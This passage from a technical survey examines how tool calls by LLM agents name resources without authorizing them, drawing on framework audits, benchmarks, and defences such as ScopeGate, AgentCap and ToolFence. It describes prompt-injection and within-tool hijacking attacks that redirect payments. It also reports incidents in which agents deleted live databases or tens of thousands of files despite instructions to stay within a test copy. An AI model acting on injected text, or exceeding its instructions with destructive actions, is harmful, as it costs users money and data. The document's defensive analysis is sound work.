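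The approach is weaker when a single task needs broad authority. Bucci and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. It needs permission to move money, and it could use the same permission to put the user's savings into a risky investment. The operator also may not know in advance which permissions an agent will need, because the model works out the steps as it goes. If the agent asks the user for each new permission, the user may start approving requests without reading them and eventually grant a large set to stop the interruptions.

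Even the narrowest token that allows an agent to do a task may cover two resources that the agent can confuse. Tymshare's compiler would have had a similar problem with a license for `STAT` alone. Ann's agent needs to read her mailbox and send a message, and it can forward the wrong invoice well within a minute. Using a separate agent for the task protects her other accounts, but both invoices are in her mailbox. To prevent the mistake, the authority to forward would have to cover only the message and recipient Ann meant.

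## Tool arguments written by a model name resources without authorizing them

Suppose Ann runs an online shop and tells her agent, "Send my payouts to my savings account from now on." The model writes this tool call:

```
update_payout_account(account="acct_2083")
```

If the call succeeds, the shop's earnings will go to `acct_2083`. Software usually checks three things first:

| Check | What it establishes | A call it would reject |
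|---|---|---|
| List of tools | The agent has a function with this name | `change_bank(account="acct_2083")` |
| Type schema | The arguments have the right names and form | `update_payout_account(account=true)` |
| Credential | The agent may change the shop's payout settings | Any call with an expired token |

A *type schema* describes the arguments that a function accepts. Here it might require one text argument, `account`, that begins with `acct_`. Every account number has that form, so the schema cannot distinguish Ann's savings account from her old current account or a thief's. The other two checks cannot distinguish them either.

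Models now make few mistakes that these checks could catch, at least when software enforces the schema. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten models prompts designed to cause invalid calls. With an enforced schema, the frontier and mid-range models produced invalid calls in 0 to 5 percent of trials, partly because some often made no call at all. When the models instead wrote their calls as plain text for other software to parse, the rates for all ten ranged from 13 to 57 percent. A simple program that compared each call with the tool list and the schema caught every invalid one. But Iyer points out that no such program can reject a call that fits the schema but isn't the one intended, because neither the list nor the schema contains information about intent.

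### Where the account number came from

The runtime receives the same string, `acct_2083`, wherever it came from. Ann may have typed it herself. The model may have copied it from a document, such as a letter from her bank or a stranger's email, or made it up because Ann never gave an account number.

Those characters only name an account, even if Ann typed them. Her typing them is good evidence of what she wants, but the authority comes from the shop's credential, which would work just as well with `acct_2084`.

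The origin of a value can help software judge whether the value is right, as in the origin labels of Rajani and colleagues. Origin is not conclusive, because Ann can mistype a number, and sometimes the number should come from a document. If she asks the agent to pay an invoice, the model has to read the account number on it. An attacker can exploit this by getting the model to use a number from somewhere else. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls an attack "within-tool hijacking" when it keeps the intended function but changes a sensitive argument, such as the recipient or the amount.

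### What three agent frameworks check by default

Most developers do not write the code that carries out tool calls. They use a *framework*, a library that passes messages between the model and the tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three widely used packages at fixed versions. The audit asked whether each package checks the actual values in a call before running the tool:

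| Software | How it limits the agent | What it does with argument values by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | A list of tools | Usually checks their form, then runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | A list of tools | Passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit (payments) | A list of permitted actions and the scope of a Stripe key | Forwards them, including amounts, customers and web addresses |

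All three restrict which tools an agent can use, but none refuses unauthorized argument values by default. LangChain, for example, finds the tool that matches the function name in the model's output and runs it with the model's arguments. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but LangChain does not use that code's result to decide whether to run the call. A person can be required to approve calls, but only if developers set this up.

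The "capability gates" in the title are the limits on tools. A tool list resembles Dennis and Van Horn's C-lists, because the model can call any function on it and no others. But a single entry for `update_payout_account` lets the model call that function with any account number. The model's authority is therefore fairly explicit for functions but ambient for the resources they act on.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent with a mock payment system and gave it a prepared tool call that sent payouts to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain carried out the call, and a similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the call was prepared in advance, these tests don't measure how often a model would write a harmful one.

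The audit does not describe the missing check as a vulnerability in the frameworks, and to some extent they cannot avoid it. LangChain's developers cannot know which accounts belong to Ann. A framework could refuse to run payment tools until someone supplied a policy, but the history of Java's Security Manager suggests that many developers would supply one that allowed everything. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's remote tool server may perform checks that the audit did not cover.

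### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of 27 models. While working on a task, each model read text from an attacker that presented a harmful action as part of the job. The test counted how often the model attempted the action and blocked any real effect:

| Models | Mean rate of attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cheaper models | 0.603 | gpt-4o-mini 1.000, gemini-3.1-flash-lite 0.980 |
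| 15 flagship models | 0.189 | glm-5.2 0.087, gemini-3.1-pro-preview 0.000 |

Cheaper models matter because companies are likely to use them for large volumes of routine work, although the test includes no data on which models they use. The difference between the averages is large, but Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for it, and both groups include models with unusually high rates. The test also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

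In a separate comparison, mistral-large attempted the harmful action in 2.7 percent of trials when the attack text simply demanded it, and in 45.9 percent when the text made the action seem necessary for the task. A developer who tested only simple demands could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

One independent researcher wrote all the scenarios for that comparison. Each was a single exchange, and the attacker's text always arrived in the same way. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often real agents go wrong, and none of them measures successful theft. They do show that the risk a developer takes by relying on the model to refuse varies greatly between models.

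### Checking values against a fixed policy

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary software that sits between the model and the tools. No language model takes part in its decisions. It examines each call in five stages:

1. **Scope:** the policy must include the tool.
2. **Authorization:** each restricted argument must have a value from a list that the operator wrote.
3. **Money:** the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set limit.
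4. **Repetition:** for actions that should happen only once, trusted software must supply a key that identifies the request, so that a repeated call does not pay twice.
5. **Default:** ScopeGate refuses anything that fails a stage or causes an error.

When ScopeGate received the call that LangChain had carried out, it refused it at stage 2. It also did well in the other tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
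| 48 prepared attempts to get around the checks | None succeeded |
| 40 rounds against an attacking model that saw the reasons for each refusal | 29 unauthorized calls, all refused |
| 10 legitimate calls | All allowed |
| 10 runs of a payment agent using Latam-GPT | 10 unauthorized calls, all refused |

The prepared attempts showed that an early version wrongly accepted an amount of NaN, a special value that means "not a number". Every greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that checks only whether the amount is above the limit accepts it. So stage 3 now requires a finite number within the range.

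In the payout tests, the list of permitted accounts had one entry, `acct_MERCHANT_001`. ScopeGate only had to compare two strings to refuse every other account, so the results mostly show that its code works as intended. They provide little evidence about whether a business with thousands of customers could write a usable policy. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to estimate how often ScopeGate would interfere with normal work.

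In effect, ScopeGate keeps an access control list for argument values. The account number still carries no authority, and the model still does not choose a credential. If both of Ann's accounts are on the list, ScopeGate will accept either one, even if she meant the other. If her savings account is new, somebody has to add it before the agent can use it. Mellafe Zuvic insists that entries never come from a model's output, even indirectly, because text that misled the model about an account could also put that account on the list. Since stage 2 checks only restricted arguments, a customer number that the operator forgot to restrict would pass unchecked.

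### Names that models invent

A list of permitted accounts would also block an account number that the model made up. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, had nine open-weight models call biomedical research tools, each with reasoning on and off. Between 5.5 and 19.7 percent of the models' calls contained at least one invented value, mostly settings, file paths and options. When a request left out a required value, the models made one up in as many as 62.1 percent of cases, and the most accurate model did so in 27.6 percent. All nine were small enough to run on one graphics card, so these rates may not apply to the strongest models.

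An invented name often matches no existing resource, and the agent gets an error. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,398 runs by coding agents and found that 43.9 percent included at least one call based on a false assumption about the project or its tools. Usually the agent had named a file, or part of a Python package, that did not exist. When agents recovered from such a mistake, they typically needed three more steps. The runs come from an existing public collection, so they do not show how often current models make these mistakes.

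A wrong identifier is more dangerous when the call returns no error. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes an agent that looked up faults at a factory's bonding station. The station's identifier was `S4`, but the model wrote `BOND-1`. The database had no records for `BOND-1`, so the agent reported no faults at the station with the highest fault rate on the line. In a test with simulated factories, 31 of 72 calls (43 percent) used an identifier that did not exist, and only 14 returned the right data. When the schema listed the valid identifiers, all 72 calls were correct. Chethan tested only Qwen3-32B and warns against applying the 43 percent rate to other models.

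Sometimes an invented name does lead somewhere, because a stranger has registered it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 for nearly 200,000 pieces of code and checked the packages they named against npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Package mentions that named a nonexistent package, by model | 3.6% to 5.0% |
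| Average for commercial models in 2024 | 5.2% |
| Average for open models in 2024 | 21.7% |
| Invented names that all five models produced | 104 |
| Invented names that someone registered within about six months | 25 of 2,282 |

The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, now did about as well as the others, but the best rate had hardly changed since 2024. An attacker can register a name that models often invent and wait for developers to install the package, which then runs with the developers' authority. At least one of the 25 registered packages contained malware, and the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry, which might avoid many of these mistakes.

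Checking that a name exists is quick and useful. Shan and colleagues built a tool that does this for files and packages, usually in under two milliseconds, and agents that received its warnings corrected about 95 percent of their invalid calls. But the check no longer catches an invented package name once an attacker registers it, because the name then exists. It also cannot catch a call that names the wrong file or account if that file or account is real.

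### The same flaw on websites

Websites had a similar problem long before AI agents. Suppose Ben logs in to his bank and finds his statement at an address ending in `statements/1041`. He changes the number to 1042 and sees Carol's statement. The bank checked that he was logged in and that the statement existed, but not whether he was allowed to read it.

CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), an advisory from American and Australian security agencies, calls this an *insecure direct object reference*. It lists several leaks that such flaws caused, including one in 2019 that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. The newer name is *broken object level authorization*. According to Auth0, the name changed because the old one suggested that the identifier was at fault. The bank's mistake was to treat the number 1042, which is only a name, as permission.

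CISA tells developers to check the form of every input, as a type schema does, and to check separately whether the user may make the request. It also recommends replacing short numbers with long random identifiers, but warns that the identifiers should not serve as security capabilities. Both points apply to agents. A random identifier that a model invents will almost certainly match nothing, but the model can copy a random identifier from a misleading email as easily as a short number.

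*API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, a summary of the flaw, suggests taking identifiers from the user's login session instead of from the request. An agent runtime can do this too, but only if there is one possible resource. A tool that shows Ann her own profile needs no argument, because the runtime can fill in her identifier from her session. `update_payout_account` needs an argument because Ann could have chosen any of several accounts.

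### When the service's own check is enough

Since websites fix this flaw by checking each request at the service, one might think that agents need nothing more. The service knows who owns each record, and its check works no matter which framework or model sent the request. Whether that is enough depends on the agent's credential and on which wrong resource the model names:

| Agent's credential | The model's mistake | Does the service's check stop it? |
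|---|---|---|
| Ann's own | It opens Ben's invoice | Yes |
| Ann's own | It opens the wrong one of Ann's invoices | No |
| A service account for all customers | It opens Ben's invoice | No |
| The shop's own | It sends payouts to a stranger's account | Only if the service checks who owns that account |

The first row is the web flaw, and the usual remedy works. If the agent acts only with Ann's authority, a service that checks ownership will protect Ben however badly the model behaves. This is a good reason to give an agent the user's own token instead of a broad service account, and to fix services that do not check ownership.

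Even a correct access check can let an agent open the wrong customer's record if the agent uses a service account. Auth0 notes that a service should check whether the caller may access the record, rather than simply compare the user's identifier with the one on the record, because an administrator may be entitled to see everyone's profile. If the agent's account covers all customers, that check passes for every customer's record. Ben's invoice is then safe only if the runtime or the tool checks which customer the agent is working for.

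Ann's own token does not help when both invoices are hers, because the service receives the model's tool call and not her request.

The payout account is a different case because it is a destination. A payment service checks whether the shop may change its payout settings, and the shop is allowed to. The new account is a value in those settings, so the shop doesn't need permission from the account's owner, just as nobody needs a recipient's permission to send an email. Some services verify who owns a bank account, which would stop the theft. But that check would not help if Ann owned both accounts, or if she asked the agent to pay a supplier and it picked the wrong one.

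The runtime has more information than the service because it has Ann's original request, but that request may not identify a single record. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a customer-service test. When a search returned the added customer first, agents using earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

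## When a request in plain language could mean more than one resource

Ann, who knows three people called Sam, has been editing a contract with her agent and types "send it to Sam". A colleague at the next desk would probably know which draft and which Sam she meant. The agent has to replace "it" and "Sam" with identifiers before it can write a tool call. It can choose the wrong draft or the wrong Sam even if there is no attacker and it invents nothing, because every identifier it considers belongs to a real file or person.

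### From "Sam" to an address

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, break this work into steps that other software could check:

1. **Find candidates.** The agent searches contacts, recent messages and calendars for everyone whom "Sam" could mean.
2. **Rank them.** It gives each candidate a score from 0 to 1 for how well that person fits the request.
3. **Choose, ask or stop.** It acts only if the best candidate has a high enough score and a clear lead over the next one.

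Let s₁ and s₂ be the two highest scores, τ the lowest acceptable score and δ the smallest acceptable lead. The agent may act only if

s₁ > τ and s₁ − s₂ > δ.

With τ = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the search for Sam might end in any of these ways:

| Best candidate | Next candidate | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Ortiz, 0.90 | Sam Lee, 0.35 | Sends the contract to Ortiz |
| Sam Ortiz, 0.90 | Sam Lee, 0.85 | Asks, because both fit |
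| Sam Ortiz, 0.45 | Sam Lee, 0.10 | Asks, because neither fits well |

An agent without such a rule would send the contract to Ortiz every time. The agent also has to resolve the word "it" in the same way. If it gets each reference right 90 percent of the time, independently, it gets both right only 81 percent of the time.

The rule can't help if the search misses the right person. Suppose Ann means a Sam who appears only in her chat program, but the agent searches only her email. Sam Ortiz may then get a high score, with no other candidate close to him. An old memory can cause the same error. Suppose the agent noted in March that "Sam" is Ann's accountant, and that accountant left in June. The name now refers to someone else, just as a file path can come to point to a different file, but the note still gives the old accountant a high score.

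Extra context can also make an agent too confident. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions, found that models asked for clarification less often when they were given retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

Babu and Indukuri gave five models tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Models that had to act at once did worst when the answer depended on time. When asked to move a launch event, they nearly always moved a different meeting about the launch. They made fewer errors when names were the same or similar, choosing the wrong person in 20 percent of runs where people shared a name and never choosing the wrong one of two near-duplicate records.

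### One mistake under two grants

Suppose Ann's shop has three databases. `shop_live` holds customers' orders. `shop_test_a` was created in 2024, and Ben uses it every day. `shop_test_b` was created this year, but nobody has opened it since March. Ann tells her agent to "delete the old test database". She means `shop_test_b`, which is no longer used, but `shop_test_a` is older.

The agent might have Ann's own credential, which can delete any database, or a narrower one for test databases only:

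| Database the agent names | With Ann's credential | With the test-only credential |
|---|---|---|
| `shop_test_b`, which Ann meant | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| `shop_test_a` | Deletes Ben's work and reports success | Deletes Ben's work and reports success |
| `shop_live` | Deletes the orders and reports success | Returns an error |

With Ann's credential, the database server treats all three calls the same. With the narrower credential, the worst mistake only produces an error message, but this doesn't help Ben. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported a real case of the worst mistake, in which the model Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. A credential limited to test databases would have prevented the loss.

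A grant for `shop_test_b` alone would also protect Ben. But somebody has to work out which database Ann means before creating that grant. If the model does this, it can make the same mistake at that stage and receive a narrow grant that lets it delete Ben's work.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that lets a user grant an agent access to part of an application, such as one day of a calendar. In one of their examples, an agent asked to find room for a meeting makes room by deleting other events. Permission to read the calendar and create events, but not to change existing ones, would block the deletion. But Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that access control can only keep the agent's actions within the permissions granted, and cannot make it choose the correct action.

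### The test copy that led to real files

In September 2026, a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to change only a test copy of a project. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent deleted about 48,000 files from the real project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the deletion as an allegation. Cross and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both attribute the deletion to a *directory junction*, a Windows feature that, like a symbolic link, sits in one directory and leads to another. A path can therefore begin inside a test copy and end among the real files.

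The agent mistakenly believed that everything under the test directory belonged to the test copy. A careful person could make the same mistake, because a path that crosses a junction looks like any other path.

The excess authority was the agent's power to delete files in the real project, which the task never required. The developer told the agent where to work but did not take that power away. If the agent had instead held a handle for the test directory, and the system had refused to follow any path out of it, as Linux does with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the deletion would have failed at the junction. This would have been true even if the agent had still misunderstood the junction. The agent could still have ruined the test copy, but that copy was expendable.

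Other agents have also ignored or misread an instruction that nothing enforced. In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated orders to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in its catalog of 487 public reports. In 92 of the reports, an agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. That proportion does not measure how often agents fail, because people seldom publish a report about an agent that nearly deleted something.

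### Whether models notice and ask

Early tests found that models often carried on when they should have asked. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple, tested models on 1,032 scenarios with 34 tools and a simulated user. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 84.2 out of 100 when the user's first message contained everything it needed, 74.7 when the message was ambiguous or incomplete, and 42.0 when a necessary tool was missing and it should have given up. In one scenario, a search returned several locations and the model took the first without asking. These models are long out of date, but newer ones still tend to take the first result, which caused many of the wrong-account changes in the customer-service test by Zhao and colleagues.

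Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether coding agents can tell a complete request from an incomplete one. They took 500 real reports of software problems and made a second version of each that left out important details. Agents received one version or the other, and could ask a simulated user who had the full report. One set of instructions merely allowed questions, while another told the agent that they were critical to success:

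| Model | Failed to ask when details were missing (allowed / urged) | Asked when nothing was missing (allowed / urged) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |

Urging made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask more often in both cases, and Llama asked about almost everything. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds when urged. The test counted only questions asked in the first three turns. The missing details mostly concerned how the software should behave, not which of several resources the user meant.

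Training can help a model choose between similar tools. Hathidara, Yu and Schreiber (2025), in *Disambiguation-Centric Finetuning Makes Enterprise Tool-Calling LLMs More Realistic and Less Risky*, studied an assistant for business software made by SAP, their employer. Between 35 and 38 percent of its users' requests matched several nearly identical tools. They trained six open-weight models on 5,000 artificial conversations in which the assistant had to ask questions to find the right tool. They tested the models on 119 other tools, counting a conversation as correct only if the first tool call used the right tool and arguments. Gemma-3-27B improved from 21 to 89 percent, and Llama-3.3-70B from 11 to 79 percent. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 62 percent at best. The comparison favors the trained models, because the same software that generated their training conversations also played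 the user in the test.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests on 2026 models, tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task has a single change, such as a vaguer instruction, that means the agent should ask or refuse. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always asks or never asks scores zero.

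| Model | Pairs with an ambiguous action | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 33.0% |

Only about 30 pairs had an ambiguous action, and each model tried each task once, so the models' ranking in that column means little. The low scores across the whole group are more informative. On those pairs, the models succeeded 37 percentage points more often when they should act than when they should hold back. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

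Failing to notice a problem explains only some of these errors. In 74 percent of the failures where the problem appeared only after an agent had started work, a tool had returned the warning sign before the agent went ahead. *Knowing but Not Showing* found a similar gap in conversation. Models could often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but they rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer it.

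### Asking the user

An agent could ask whenever it has any doubt. Babu and Indukuri compared agents that had to act at once with agents that had to ask or stop unless one candidate was clearly best. Each method had 300 runs, from 60 tasks and five models:

| Result | Act at once | Ask or stop when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task correctly | 222 | 95 |
| Acted on the wrong target | 78 | 0 |
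| Asked or stopped | 0 | 205 |

The cautious agents avoided all 78 mistakes but left 127 more tasks unfinished. Babu and Indukuri report that these agents never asked unnecessarily, but they checked this only on tasks with a single plausible candidate. The target was impossible to work out without asking in only 5 of the 60 tasks, which account for 25 of the 205 questions. However, the test treated every question as an unfinished task, while a real user could have answered many of them in seconds.

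Asking more questions does not always produce better answers. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), always asking for clarification reduced the average number of wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 on one set of ambiguous questions. But it more than doubled the length of the conversations, and accuracy fell from 63 to 60 percent. Many of the clarifying questions were repetitive or irrelevant.

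A better question distinguishes between the remaining candidates. Ann can answer "Sam Ortiz, your accountant, or Sam Lee at the print shop?" in one word, whereas "Which Sam?" leaves her to work out how to identify him. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) proposes asking only when the answer would change the result. If a customer asks the size of "that jacket" and every jacket in view is a medium, the assistant can say "medium" without asking which one. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* describes an agent that chooses its questions by how uncertain it is about each part of a request. Its coverage on ambiguous tasks was 7 to 39 percent higher than that of other methods, and it asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

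### Showing the target, or letting the user pick it

An agent that is confident in its choice of database will not ask Ann which one she meant, even when the choice is wrong. A confirmation screen can catch some of these mistakes, but only if it describes the database the agent found instead of repeating Ann's request. She would say yes to "Delete the old test database?" whichever database the agent had chosen, but probably not to "Delete `shop_test_a`, created in 2024 and last used by Ben ten minutes ago?"

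The runtime should therefore fill in these details from the database server, because the model's description could be of the wrong database. The runtime also has to delete the same database that it showed Ann. If it looks up the name again after she approves, the name may refer to a different database, just as a file name can come to refer to a different file between a program's check and its open.

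Confirmation works less well when people cannot foresee what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, 39 percent of them deletions. It concluded that neither users nor agents could reliably tell what a tool call would do to the files. The developer with the test copy might well have approved a confirmation screen that showed a path inside the test directory. People also stop reading confirmations that appear too often.

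Alternatively, Ann could pick the database from a list, and the runtime could give the agent permission to delete only that one. Her choice would then both designate the database and grant the permission, as when a user picks a file in the selection window that Watson and colleagues suggested for Capsicum.

### When an interruption is worth it

An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so it may have to stop, and it should stop before it changes anything. Seven of the models that Liu and colleagues tested canceled a flight and only then detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Stopping at that point leaves the traveler with no flight. An agent can avoid this by identifying every resource in a task before taking the first step it cannot undo.

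When somebody is available, the agent can compare the cost of a question with the cost of a mistake. If p is the chance that its guess is wrong, L the time a mistake would cost and q the time a question takes, it should ask when

pL > q.

Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance of guessing wrong about which resource Ann means, and answering a question would take her 20 seconds. Opening the wrong document might waste 30 seconds, so guessing would waste 1.5 seconds on average, and the agent should open the likeliest document without asking. Deleting the wrong database might take eight hours to repair, so guessing would waste 24 minutes on average, and the agent should ask.

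Current models do not seem to be more cautious when a task would change data. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, they correctly held back in 58.5 percent of tasks that would have changed data and 61.8 percent of those that only asked for information. A developer can compensate by labeling tools by risk, as Babu and Indukuri did, and having the runtime require confirmation for deletions but not for reads.

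A developer can also reduce L. If Ann could restore a deleted database within a minute, she would lose an average of three seconds when the agent guessed, and it would not need to interrupt her. But the agent must not be able to alter or delete the backup. On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that he recovered them only because the storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not alter or delete.

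## Attaching authority to each tool call

Some newer systems try to refuse a call that would change the wrong resource, whereas a backup limits the damage afterward. The model still writes account numbers, file names and addresses as text, but the runtime no longer attaches one standing credential to all of its calls. Software outside the model decides separately whether to allow each call, as ScopeGate does with its list of permitted values.

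These systems were designed mainly to stop *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent will read. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulated attacks, and it is less informative about agents that choose the wrong resource without any attacker.

### A token for one payment

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools. A *policy engine* decides whether to allow a proposed call and signs a token for it if it does. A *gateway* then checks the token and passes the call to the tool.

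Suppose Ann tells her agent, "Pay acct_7731 the 120 dollars I owe the plumber." The model proposes `send_money(recipient="acct_7731", amount=120)` and declares that its purpose is `pay_bill`. Under AgentCap's sample banking policy, the token would contain:

| Field | Value for Ann's payment |
|---|---|
| Token number and log entry | Unique to this token |
| Agent and session | Ann's agent, in this session |
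| Action and resource | Write to `bank_account/transfers` |
| Declared purpose | `pay_bill` |
| Trust score at issue | At least 0.8 |
| Times of issue and expiry | 30 seconds apart |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Tokens the agent must already hold | `get_balance` |
| Group for forbidden combinations | `financial_write` |

The policy engine issues the token only if the call meets seven conditions, which it checks in order:

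1. AgentCap has not shut the agent out for earlier misbehavior.
2. The policy includes the tool.
3. Every protected argument has an acceptable origin. The recipient is protected, and `acct_7731` appears in Ann's request.
4. The policy allows the declared purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds a valid token for each required earlier step. Here it has just looked up the balance.
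7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out.

The gateway checks the token's signature, expiry and remaining budget, and whether the right agent is presenting it for the right action and resource. If the checks pass, it forwards the payment. A second payment would need a new token.

If a record in Ann's transaction history contains an instruction to pay `acct_9902` and the model obeys, the call fails condition 3 because that number appears only in text the policy labels as untrusted. Checking the declared purpose would not have stopped the call, since the model could write `pay_bill` for either account.

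The sample policy protects only the choice of recipient, not the amount. If the plumber's invoice led the model to send 1,200 dollars, the call would meet all seven conditions. The token also has no field for the recipient or the amount, so it would match a payment of any amount to anyone. AgentCap relies on its trusted wrapper, which handles the agent's calls, to send the gateway the same arguments that the policy engine checked.

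The trust score can also block legitimate calls. With the default settings, each refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal result closes one percent of the gap between the score and 1. `send_money` requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single refusal always blocks further payments until the score recovers. A score of 0.8 falls to 0.56 after one refusal and takes 79 normal results in a row to return to 0.8. An attacker who tricks the model into one forbidden call can therefore stop Ann from paying her plumber.

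### How many attacks AgentCap stopped

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks. They used the 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack, and another 1,054 attacked cases from InjecAgent.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without / with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without / with | Loss on ordinary tasks |
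|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% / 5.1% | 73.6% / 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% / 0% | 75.7% / 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% / 8.6% | 74.1% / 69.9% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% / 0% | 73.0% / 69.9% | 2.0 points |

The last column matters because most of an agent's work involves no attacker. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but the fall in successful attacks is far too large for that. A more serious limitation is that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and of the benchmark's own user tasks. They fixed the policies before the tests, but a business could not know its customers' requests so well in advance. The attackers also did not adapt their attacks to AgentCap.

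Three kinds of attack still worked against GPT-4o. The first aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which never passes through the gateway. The second changed an argument that the policy did not protect, and the third inserted a value through a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of narrow authority more directly, by replaying the same model's requests with different tokens. After reading attack text, five small models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. With a broad token, 1,649 of these actions went through. With a token limited to the task's actions and resources, none did. The requests were identical, so the difference came from the tokens. Requiring proof that the sender owned the token blocked nothing further, and neither did a separate policy engine. But Hagverdiyev supplied the correct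 permissions for all 128 scenarios, so the experiment does not show how to produce a good narrow grant.

### Passing a token to another agent

Suppose Ann's agent hands the payment to a second agent that specializes in banking. Under AgentCap, it can sign a new token derived from its own, provided that

action′ = action, resource′ = resource, budget′ ≤ budget, expiry′ ≤ expiry, depth′ < depth.

The primes mark the new token's values, and *depth* is how many more times agents may pass the authority on. Depth falls at every step, so each chain must end. The gateway follows the chain back to the token that the policy engine signed, and it refuses the call if anyone has revoked a token in the chain. The agents must share a session, and the policy must let the first type of agent delegate to the second.

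This is attenuation, but it never narrows the resource. The banking agent receives authority over all of `bank_account/transfers`, just as the first agent did. The rule also compares each token only with its parent, so by itself it does not stop an agent with a budget of one call from giving two other agents a budget of one call each.

Other designs narrow the resource too. In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), a coordinating agent limits a token to a company's projects and passes it to a manager agent, which limits it further to reading and passes it to a database agent. Neither the coordinator nor the manager has to contact the server that issued the token, whereas an OAuth token exchange would require this. In *AIP* (2026), each agent can also only narrow the authority it received, and must record the purpose of the delegation. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker of about 160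 lines of Python issues a narrower, short-lived token at each step. In that paper's tests, the broker blocked all four kinds of attack, including a confused deputy.

### ToolFence fixes the values for each task

AgentCap applies the same policy to every request. ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues built against within-tool hijacking, produces new permissions for each one. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model receives only Ann's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It lists the calls that the task should need and sets a rule for each argument:

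- **Exact:** the argument must equal a value from the request or from a trusted record.
- **Derived:** the argument must appear in the output of a particular tool.
- **Free:** the agent may choose the argument, because it does not affect authority.

Ann's request would produce permission for one call to `send_money`, with exactly the arguments `acct_7731` and 120. A *monitor*, which contains no language model, compares the values in each call with those the permission allows. It also checks that the task has reached the right stage and that the permission has a use left. It reserves that use before sending the payment, so two simultaneous calls cannot both succeed. The monitor would refuse a payment to `acct_9902` or a payment of 1,200 dollars to the plumber.

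The two systems differ more when Ann says, "Pay the bill in plumber.txt," because the account number is in the file and not in her request. AgentCap would refuse the number unless the policy already labeled that file's contents as trusted. ToolFence can accept a number from that file and still refuse one from an email.

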